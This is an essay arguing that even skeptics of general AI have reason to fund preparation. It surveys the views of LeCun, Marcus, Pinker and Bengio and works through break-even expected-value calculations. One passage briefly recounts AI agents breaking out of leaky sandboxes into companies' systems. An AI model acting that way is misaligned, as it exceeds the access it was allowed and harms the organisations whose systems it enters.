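# Asymmetric Stakes: The Case for Preparing for General AI When Its Arrival Is Uncertain

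## What the skeptics doubt and what the argument asks of them

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large companies are trying to build it. Most of their systems use deep learning, which involves training a large network of simple computing units on huge amounts of data. The best-known products of deep learning are large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some prominent scientists doubt that these methods will lead to general AI soon, or at all. This doubt doesn't imply that AI is safe, and several of these skeptics don't believe it is.

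Some people argue that even a skeptic should want the world to prepare for general AI. They reason that general AI may arrive despite the skeptics' doubts, and that if nobody has prepared, it may cause an irreversible catastrophe. Preparing for a general AI that never comes, they say, wastes only a limited amount of money and effort. They conclude that even a modest chance that the skeptics are wrong is reason enough to prepare.

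People can accept the argument without believing that general AI is coming, which is most of its appeal. But the argument depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. The worst kind is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. A war that killed a hundred million people would be horrible, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

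The reasoning also leans on expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with one chance in a hundred of paying $1,000 has an expected value of $10. The mathematician Timothy Gowers applied the same idea to AI after he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and the stakes were high. If mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, wrote Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. (That is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of everyone alive is a little over eight million people.)

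### Four different claims

In September 2026 several employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote online that AI might kill everyone within years. The computer scientist Cal Newport thought this was nonsense. Newport (2026) argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that people have no idea how to create a superintelligent machine, meaning one too capable for humans to control. He added that nobody knows whether such a machine is possible, and that if it is, building it will take many key innovations, so bigger LLMs won't be nearly enough.

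It is easy to come away from a passage like that thinking there is nothing to worry about. Newport himself doesn't conclude that, as his title makes plain. Four claims are in play here, and they need separate evidence:

- Deep learning will not reach general AI.
- General AI is far off.
- General AI is impossible.
- AI poses no grave danger.

Even if deep learning is a dead end, AI is safe only if no other method leads to general AI and if AI that falls short of general ability can do no grave harm. Both are substantial further assumptions. At the start of a talk on existential risk, the physicist Michael Nielsen said that it doesn't matter to the question of danger whether superintelligence comes from LLMs or from a different approach (*ASI existential risk*, 2025).

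Nielsen made the same argument about timing. He granted that superintelligence may be many decades away, but said the basic concerns remain if people eventually build it. Concluding that there is no grave danger also requires assuming that there will be time to prepare later, that the warning will be clear when it comes, and that nothing terrible will happen in the meantime. Someone might defend these assumptions, but they would need arguments beyond the long timeline itself.

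The claim that general AI is impossible is a harder objection to answer. If general AI cannot exist, it cannot hurt anyone, and preparing for it in particular is a waste. Weaker AI systems might still help someone start a war or spread a disease, however. To reject preparation for general AI on these grounds, a skeptic also has to be nearly certain that it is impossible. Saying "We don't even know if it's possible" is not enough, because it leaves the possibility open.

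A skeptic can also expect machines to become as clever as people but see no grave danger in them. Yann LeCun comes close to this view.

### What the skeptics think is missing

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on deep learning, objects to language models rather than to neural networks in general. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he described the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS." Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he said AI needs mental models of how the world works, learned from sensory input such as video, along with consistent memory and the ability to plan and reason. A system with a world model could choose its actions by predicting their results. On this view, text alone will not produce such a system.

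By then LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, had founded his own company, AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion. If he is right about language models, the money and talent may move to a method that works better, and he is trying to make that happen.

LeCun has different reasons for being calm about danger. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covered his remarks in Seoul on October 12. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. He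 was just as calm about recent cases in which AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. He said the agents did what people had asked of them, and the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were leaky and badly designed.

That last point also supports preparing. If competent engineering would have prevented the break-ins, then somebody has to pay for it before the next, more capable agent comes along. Jets are safe because generations of people worked to make them safe. LeCun rejects slowing development, but his optimism assumes a good deal of preparation.

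Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has studied AI and human cognition for four decades, objects more generally to how people judge progress. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she listed several fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. One is the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step toward general intelligence, which she illustrated with an old joke about a monkey who climbs a tree and counts it as progress toward the moon. Another is the habit of describing programs with words like "understand" and "learn," which suggest that programs do these things as people do. She still has doubts about measurement. In March 2026, she and Riley discussed an AI test that both used to like and now have mixed feelings about (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue similarly in *Rumors of AGI's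 arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce that general AI is already here confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world.

These are reasons to doubt a forecast, not to be sure of the opposite one. Recent events have also weakened the stronger versions of these doubts. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI #196* that in November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The complaint about gamed benchmarks doesn't apply here, because an open problem has no answer key. LeCun's remarks in Seoul already allowed for such a result. He said current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, which are large exceptions. But a skeptic can fairly reply that a system may excel at proofs and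 still be unable to run a kitchen.

### Pinker, Aaronson and the sped-up Einstein

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has a more radical doubt, because he thinks the question of whether AI will reach general intelligence is badly posed. He made this case in June 2022 in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about GPT-3, then a leading language model, and whether larger models of the same kind would keep getting better. Aaronson published both sides in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

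Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether larger models will lead to general AI. He answered no to the first. GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words of training text, or some 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. On the second, he objected to the term "general AI" itself and proposed that intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that goals come from outside the system and no system knows all the laws of its world, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He concluded that the future holds "just better and better gadgets," and no omnipotent superintelligence.

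Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence either, so he offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Such a machine is possible in principle if the brain is a kind of computer, because one could simulate Einstein neuron by neuron. Almost anyone would call it superintelligent if it were combined with fast copies of von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself. Whether people can build it is therefore an engineering question, and Aaronson said that nobody knew the answer.

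Pinker was not persuaded. He replied that Einstein himself was not exceptional in many areas, and that searching for a scientific theory is an exponentially large problem, so a thousandfold speedup makes little difference. Experiments also take time that faster thinking can't shorten, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. Aaronson answered the point about search by saying that the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts, in addition to the extra speed. That seems right. The point about experiments is better, but it limits how fast general AI could change the world and is no reason to think it won't arrive.

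The argument for preparing also doesn't depend on the "wonder stuff" that Pinker mocks. General AI, as defined above, depends on which tasks a system can do. If the gadgets keep improving until they can do nearly everything that human experts do, they will meet that definition, whether or not anyone calls them intelligent.

Aaronson also predicted that people would know vastly more by the end of the decade. One sign he named was whether models could produce original mathematical proofs, and they did so before then.

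Pinker has never denied that AI has dangers. In 2022 he named mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people, and deception, and he expected each to need its own mix of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. His recent writing also separates AI's dangers from predictions of doom. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, addressed a blogger who takes extinction risk seriously. The letter was published in September with a summary line that acknowledges the dangers of AI and suggests that "doomerism may be counterproductive." Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the topic dishonorable. In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. A few days later he appeared on Shermer's podcast. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t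 Add Up*, listed the questions for the episode: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where precise-sounding odds of extinction come from.

### The case of Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and probably the best-known critic of language models, is the clearest example of someone who doubts the technology but still fears it.

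In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning and an old opponent of Marcus, began to worry publicly about AI. Marcus amplified the worry on Twitter with a thought experiment that involved a 1% risk. He also signed an open letter, organized by the Future of Life Institute, supporting a global pause in AI development. People were baffled and wondered whether he had changed his mind about language models.

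Marcus replied in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that he had not. He still considered LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to general AI, a phrase he shares with LeCun, and did not see radical self-improvement by machines as an immediate possibility. But a system doesn't have to be brilliant to do damage. Power matters more, and it often comes down to access. A single idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world. His near-term fear was "MAI risk," the risk from mediocre AI, unreliable software that millions of people use and that companies connect to everything else. One startup had just raised $350 million to let language models operate other software. Criminals or terrorists might use such tools, and he could imagine a chain of events that ended in nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic.

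Marcus called the 1% "just a thought experiment" and said that nobody has any idea how likely these outcomes are, only that the chance isn't zero. He also agreed with Hinton that it was reasonable to worry now about machines that would not arrive in the next year or two. That is very nearly the argument for preparing, even though Marcus thought the leading technology was the wrong approach. By May the two agreed on more. Marcus reported in *AI risks, short-term and long* that they both saw serious risk over the short and the long term, though they still disagreed about the technical details.

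Marcus should not be cited in support of more than this. In a June 2023 interview in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he said that existential threats might be overblown for the moment and that he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete." He had declined to sign a one-line statement, backed by many AI executives, that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He worried more about lack of control over AI, and thought AI's risks were serious but "maybe not literally existential."

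Marcus's position in 2026 is much the same, though he is angrier at the companies. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he told an audience in December 2025 that nobody can really align LLMs, that is, make them reliably do what people intend. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026) rejected the idea that AI would end humanity by 2030. He wrote that machines are not superintelligent yet, though presumably they will be eventually, and that he had never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every last person. He added that a decade of talk about doom had mostly made the leading AI companies richer, and that the safety work funded by believers in doom had not produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem.

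That last complaint damages the argument more than anything he says about language models, because if preparation doesn't reduce the risk, even a large risk is no reason to prepare.

### Preparing, regulating and pausing

Marcus, LeCun and Gowers might all say they favor "doing something about AI," but they would mean different things. Despite his skepticism, Marcus wants stronger rules. He said self-regulation is "not enough" in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later, in an interview covered by Moriarty (2026) in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he warned that AI would lead to deaths. LeCun accepts safety standards but opposes a slowdown, and Gowers has publicly endorsed research.

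Preparing means working on safety before anyone has established the danger: research, testing, monitoring, emergency plans, and legal powers that a government holds in reserve. Companies can keep building and selling AI in the meantime. Regulating means imposing binding rules that change what companies may do now, such as licenses, compulsory tests or liability for harm. Pausing means stopping the development of more powerful systems for a time. These categories overlap slightly. A government that makes safety tests compulsory is regulating, even if the tests are preparation, and a reserve power becomes regulation when a minister uses it.

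The distinction matters because the argument depends on the claim that unneeded action does little harm. That's plausible for a research program or an emergency plan. It is less plausible for regulation, which can burden useful products and small firms. A long pause could be very harmful if the skeptics about danger are right, since it would delay whatever good AI can do. In a 2023 interview reported by TerraDaily, Marcus called for "serious regulation" but also said that AI not yet invented might help with science, medicine and elder care. So someone can accept the three-sentence argument without supporting a pause, because a probability high enough to justify preparing may be too low to justify pausing.

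But the measures that are easiest to defend on cost may also remove the least risk. Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medalist who founded the institute that Gowers advises, admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

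## How the argument works: two possible mistakes and a break-even probability

The argument for preparing is older than ChatGPT. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, all researchers with long records of important work, when we would achieve superintelligence. His question used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

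Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon," so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints some of their comments, including one fellow's estimate of "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

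Two academics, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, replied in the same magazine. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come and never asked whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey himself. He had answered "more than 25 years," and he was worried. If a danger doesn't count because it is more than 25 years away, they said, then people should ignore climate change too. They added that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers and did ask about danger. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. (That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since "on balance bad" covers a lot of outcomes that fall well short of catastrophe.)

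They also cited Ernest Rutherford, then perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, who on September 11, 1933, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine." Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and bombs followed within a few years.

The story proves less than it seems to. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, explains that Rutherford was discussing reactions set off by a proton beam, which is a hopeless way to produce energy. Szilard's idea used neutrons. Rutherford was right about the proton method, but the bomb came by another route. Someone who doubts deep learning could likewise be right about it, and general AI could still arrive another way. The historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and talked the idea down on purpose.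 Experts have also been right to dismiss many other ideas as moonshine, but those stories are rarely retold.

Etzioni's own view was milder than his headline. That October, he said in Scientific American's interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that it was "absolutely" possible that AI could spell doom over a thousand years, and he admitted that the fellows might be wrong about the timing. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 or 100 years or more. He worried that talk of the distant future would distract people from jobs and weapons. This concern is about the downside of preparing, and it's a much better objection than the survey.

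Preparation may need to start now even if the danger is decades away. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still argued for starting research, because making sure that smarter-than-human AI turned out well would probably take several decades. For example, if the work takes 30 years and human-level AI is 30 years away, the work has to start now to be finished in time.

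### Bengio's version

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and has often debated him since, went through a long list of reasons people give for not worrying in 2024. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* begins with people who think general AI is impossible or centuries away. Bengio set aside their doubts about "true" intelligence and consciousness, since the danger depends on what machines can do, and he saw no scientific reason to think that humans are the pinnacle of intelligence.

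He told those who think general AI is many decades away that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that laws, regulatory bodies and treaties take years, if not decades, to set up. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away. He acknowledged that progress might now stall, and recommended planning both for that and for continued progress.

Bengio wants "very strong evidence" before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. This puts the burden of proof on the skeptic, which is fair if acting on a false alarm does little harm. If it does a lot of harm, the people who want action should provide some evidence too. He also writes that decision theory leads to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against serious harm before anyone has shown the harm to be likely. This doesn't necessarily follow, because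 someone who applies decision theory weighs the possible losses and their probabilities on both sides, and may find that a precaution isn't worth taking. Bengio weighs both sides himself later in the essay, when he argues that doubling life expectancy quickly isn't worth a risk of everyone dying.

### Two choices and two outcomes

A government that has to decide before it knows who is right can go wrong in two ways. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no recommendation about which mistake to risk. To get one, it helps to put letters on the things that matter:

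- p is the chance that general AI arrives in the period considered.
- q is the chance of catastrophe if it arrives and nobody has prepared.
- e is the share of that risk which preparation removes.
- L is the size of the loss.
- C is the cost of preparing.

The possible results then fit in a small table, in which "skeptics right" means only that general AI doesn't arrive in the period.

| | Skeptics right | Skeptics wrong |
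|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Lose C | Lose C, and face a catastrophe with probability q × (1 − e) |
| Don't prepare | Lose nothing | Face a catastrophe with probability q |

The cell where people prepare and general AI arrives still includes the catastrophe, because preparation might fail, but at a lower probability. The size of the reduction depends on e.

The argument now looks like this:

1. General AI arrives in the period with probability p.
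2. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, there is a chance q of catastrophe.
3. The catastrophe would cost L, which is enormous, and nobody could undo it.
4. Preparing removes a share e of the risk.
5. Preparing costs C, whether or not general AI arrives.
6. People should choose the option with the lower expected loss.

So they should prepare if the expected loss they avoid exceeds C. Newport's doubts about LLMs bear on p, LeCun's confidence in good engineering bears on q, and Marcus's complaint that safety work has not solved the core problem bears on e. Someone could also accept all the numbers but reject the rule, perhaps because expected values seem a bad guide when the probabilities are tiny.

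The algebra is short. Without preparation, the expected loss is p × q × L. With preparation, it is C + p × q × (1 − e) × L. The second is smaller, and preparing is worth it, if

p × q × e × L > C.

Dividing both sides by everything except p gives

p > C / (q × e × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is useful because a skeptic can judge whether the chance of general AI is above or below that figure without estimating the chance exactly. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2024) recommends that American government agencies use a similar tool, "breakeven analysis," when they can't measure a policy's benefits. They ask how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be to justify the policy.

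The judge Richard Posner used a cruder version in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He divided what the United States spent to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and treated the result as the probability implied by the spending. In one of his examples, recounted in Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a biological attack kills 100 million Americans, at a cost of $1 quadrillion. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack, so it was acting as if the annual chance were 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the real chance was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little.

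In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) points out that Posner's ratio leaves out whether the spending works, and the right amount to spend on measures that don't work is zero. Parson also mentions that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance, the same inference Etzioni makes.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration, and nobody has measured q or e.

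The loss, L, can be estimated from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to price small reductions in the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers use roughly that figure. Multiplying it by 340 million Americans gives an L of $3.4 quadrillion. Americans could never pay that, since it is about a hundred times what the country produces in a year, but the example uses it only to value small changes in risk.

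Now suppose that q is 5%, that a program of preparation removes a tenth of the risk, and that it costs $10 billion. The cost is not plucked from nowhere. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, guess that AI safety and governance might cost the United States up to $10 billion over a decade. Then

break-even p = $10 billion / (5% × 10% × $3.4 quadrillion) = $10 billion / $17 trillion ≈ 0.06%.

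That's about 1 in 1,700. Somebody who is 99% sure that general AI won't arrive in the period is still far above it.

This looks suspiciously easy, but a per-person calculation gives the same result. Ten billion dollars is about $29 for each American. At the break-even point, the program lowers each American's chance of dying by 0.06% × 5% × 10%, or about 3 in a million. At $10 million a life, that reduction is also worth about $29. People routinely pay similar amounts for similar reductions in risk.

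L could reasonably be larger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, multiplies $5 million by the whole human population. Counting foreigners, or people not yet born, lowers the break-even probability further. Posner, by contrast, wanted to value lives at a hundredth of the usual figure when the risk of death is below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons persuasive, and *The Black Hole Case* objects that a life isn't worth less because its loss is less likely. That seems right to the extent that L measures what people would lose.

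The break-even probability also depends on timing, because economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. In their most cautious calculation, Shulman and Thornley discount future benefits by 7% a year, which roughly halves the value of a life saved ten years from now. In this example, that would double the break-even probability to about 0.12%.

None of these adjustments matters as much as e. Suppose the program removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 10%. The expected benefit shrinks by a factor of 100, and the break-even probability rises to about 6%. Keeping the other numbers fixed gives the following:

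| Share of the risk that preparation removes (e) | Break-even probability (p) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 59% |

If e is below about 0.006%, the break-even probability exceeds 100%, so the program is a waste of money even if general AI is certain to arrive.

For someone who gives general AI a 1% chance, each dollar spent on preparation buys $17 of expected benefit if preparation removes a tenth of the risk, but only 17 cents if it removes a thousandth. The effect of preparing matters as much as the probability of general AI because the formula multiplies the two, so overestimating either one a hundredfold produces the same error. Yet skeptics and their opponents mostly argue about when general AI will come.

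Even careful writers have to guess how much preparation would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They say it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On cautious assumptions, that reduction is worth $646 billion to Americans, which is more than the package costs. To defend the 0.1 figure, they imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. They call this "a low bar" and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. They may be right, but this is a judgment, and if the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the benefit would not cover a $400 billion cost on the same cautious assumptions.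 AI measures also account for only about $10 billion of the cost, so the whole package could be worth its cost even if they did nothing.

### Missing from the table

The table uses the same C in both columns, but the real cost of preparing differs depending on whether general AI arrives. A reserve power costs very little until a government uses it. A testing method that engineers develop for general AI may also be useful for ordinary software, so some of the money isn't wasted even if the skeptics are right. If preparing costs C₀ when general AI doesn't arrive and C₁ when it does, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C₀ + p × C₁. For a skeptic p is small, so nearly all of the expected cost comes from C₀. Skeptics should therefore look mainly at what a measure would cost if general AI doesn't arrive.

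The "Don't prepare" row is also slightly unrealistic, because some preparation happens anyway. The article in Reason objected that Posner counted only direct spending on biodefense, when intelligence work, medical research and better communications also protect people from a biological attack. It guessed that, with all of that counted, the country was already acting as if the annual chance were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. AI companies also already do some safety work for their own reasons. In the formula, e should therefore be the share of the remaining risk that an additional program would remove, which may be much smaller than the effect of all safety work combined.

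Preparing can also do harm. A technique that makes AI easier to control also makes it more useful, and may bring general AI sooner. Bengio seems aware of this, since he favors international cooperation on safety research especially when the research doesn't increase capabilities. A weak safety test might also reassure a company into releasing a system it would otherwise have held back. In the example, the $10 billion program breaks even if it lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 1 in 340,000, so a side effect that raised the chance by the same amount would cancel that benefit. When L is huge, small chances of doing harm matter as much as small chances of doing good, so anyone who uses the argument has to count both.

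A program that passes the test is better than nothing, but it may still be worse than spending the same $10 billion on vaccines. According to an American Economic Association summary of work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, governments should consider all potential catastrophes together, because each one affects which other risks are worth taking. Pandemic prevention is one strong alternative to AI preparation. Shulman and Thornley argue that their pandemic measures would be worth the money just for preventing outbreaks as bad as COVID-19, which have happened about once a century, while there is no comparable record for general AI.

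The table also omits the good that general AI might do. This hardly matters for preparation, because people get the benefits in both rows, but it matters a lot for a pause. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, weigh very fast economic growth against extinction for an imaginary planner who acts for all of humanity. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might even give up the technology if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The second finding reverses if extra wealth can keep adding to people's welfare without limit, since enough wealth could then outweigh the chance of extinction, but the planner would still pay a lot for safety.

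The most serious omission is a row for waiting, where a government does nothing for now and prepares when general AI looks closer. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a warning early enough for late preparation to work just as well. Preparing now then helps only in the other 10% of cases, and the break-even probability in the example rises about tenfold, from 0.06% to 0.6%. A skeptic who expects plenty of warning therefore has a decent reason to want less preparation today. The strength of that reason depends on the measure, because a government can buy equipment quickly but can't speed up a treaty or thirty years of research in the same way.

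### How far this is like insurance

Suppose a homeowner pays $600 a year to insure a $400,000 house that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year. Her expected loss from fire is $400 a year, so insurance leaves her $200 a year worse off on average. Buying it is still sensible because it protects her from a loss that would ruin her. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes the general point that people are risk averse and that one very large loss can hurt more than many small ones that add up to the same sum. She can insure the house without expecting a fire, just as a skeptic can support preparing for general AI without expecting it to arrive.

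The case for preparing is stronger than the case for insurance in one way. The break-even formula doesn't assume risk aversion, so a program that passes the test is worth its cost on average, unlike the homeowner's policy.

Fire insurance pays for a new house after a fire, but no payout could replace humanity. Preparing for general AI is more like installing sprinklers, which are only worth having if they put the fire out. The homeowner also has much better information than a government has about general AI. Insurers have records of thousands of fires, her contract states what she will get, and engineers have tested the sprinklers. The people who recommend preparing for general AI have never seen the kind of disaster they want to prevent, and they can't promise that the preparations will work. Preparing may still be worthwhile at $29 a person.

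## How sure a skeptic can be that general AI is far off

In the worked example, the $10 billion program is worth its cost if general AI has more than a 0.06% chance of arriving. A skeptic who thinks the chance is lower than that, or effectively zero, has to be more confident about the future of AI than people usually are about anything so complicated. From here on, the chances given are for the next ten years, except where a forecaster uses a different period.

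### The chance that the argument is wrong

In 2008, when the physics laboratory CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, some people feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists said the risk was negligible. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how much to trust such a low estimate.

When an expert works out that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The theory behind it may be wrong, or the expert may have applied a good theory badly or slipped in the arithmetic. Mistakes like these are much more common than one in a billion. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

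P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance of the event if it is. The second is the chance that the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance of the event in that case. In their example, a solid-looking report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure.

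Retraction rates offer one way to check whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large medical database the rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. People make mistakes in simple arithmetic too. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, and NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

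Now let X be the arrival of general AI within ten years. Suppose a skeptic argues that language models lack something essential and that nobody will find the missing part in time. If the argument is sound, p is 0.1%. The skeptic is 90% sure of it, and thinks p would be 20% if it failed. Then

p = (90% × 0.1%) + (10% × 20%) = 0.09% + 2% ≈ 2.1%.

Nearly all of this comes from the second term. Even if the argument showed that general AI was flatly impossible, p would still be 2%, because the argument might be wrong. These inputs are only an illustration, so here are some others:

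| How sure the skeptic is of the argument | p, if general AI has a 20% chance when the argument fails | p, if it has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| 99.9% | 0.12% | 0.1% |

How much this matters depends on e, the share of the risk that preparation removes. If the program removes a tenth of the risk, the skeptic's original 0.1% is already above the break-even probability, so the skeptic should support the program even without applying the formula. If it removes a hundredth, break-even is 0.6%, so a skeptic at 0.1% should oppose the program, but one at 2.1% should support it. To stay below 0.6%, the skeptic in the example has to be more than 97% sure of the argument. If the program removes only a thousandth of the risk, break-even is 6%, and a skeptic at 2.1% should also oppose it.

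Uncertainty could also mean that the true chance is lower than the argument implies, but an estimate of 0.1% has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Ord and colleagues point out that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Somebody who is 99% sure that general AI will arrive by 2030 should therefore be less sure too.

Any argument might be flawed, so the floor never goes away, but a second, independent argument lowers it. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 1%, which would bring p in the example down to 0.3%. However, much of what Newport, Marcus and LeCun say rests on the same judgment, that language models lack something more training won't supply, so if that judgment is wrong, their arguments fail together.

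According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance of disaster from the collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is so small that almost any doubt about the reasoning is larger. Still, physicists had well-tested theories to reason from. Nobody has a well-tested theory of what a neural network can't learn, so a skeptic about AI has less reason to be sure than they did.

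Some skeptics never thought p was tiny. LeCun, for example, is working on a method that he expects to do better than language models.

### Chappell's 1%

The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) was tired of colleagues who dismissed AI risk without making clear whether they thought it was negligible or thought people should ignore it anyway. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, he set out a minimal argument and asked them which premise they rejected. He argued that artificial superintelligence is a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it. He wrote that nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years. Nor, he thought, can anybody be confident that humanity would long survive it. He concluded that the risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

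Chappell asserts the 1% figure without deriving it, though the formula above gives a reason to expect a number of about that size. His figure is for superintelligence, which is harder to build than general AI, so the figure for general AI should be at least as high.

The essay drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people working out how to do the most good. An AI researcher who posts as fergusq replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so each decade should start with a very small probability, "way less than 1%," which only evidence could raise. Fergusq said progress in language models was not such evidence, because they were not on the way to general AI.

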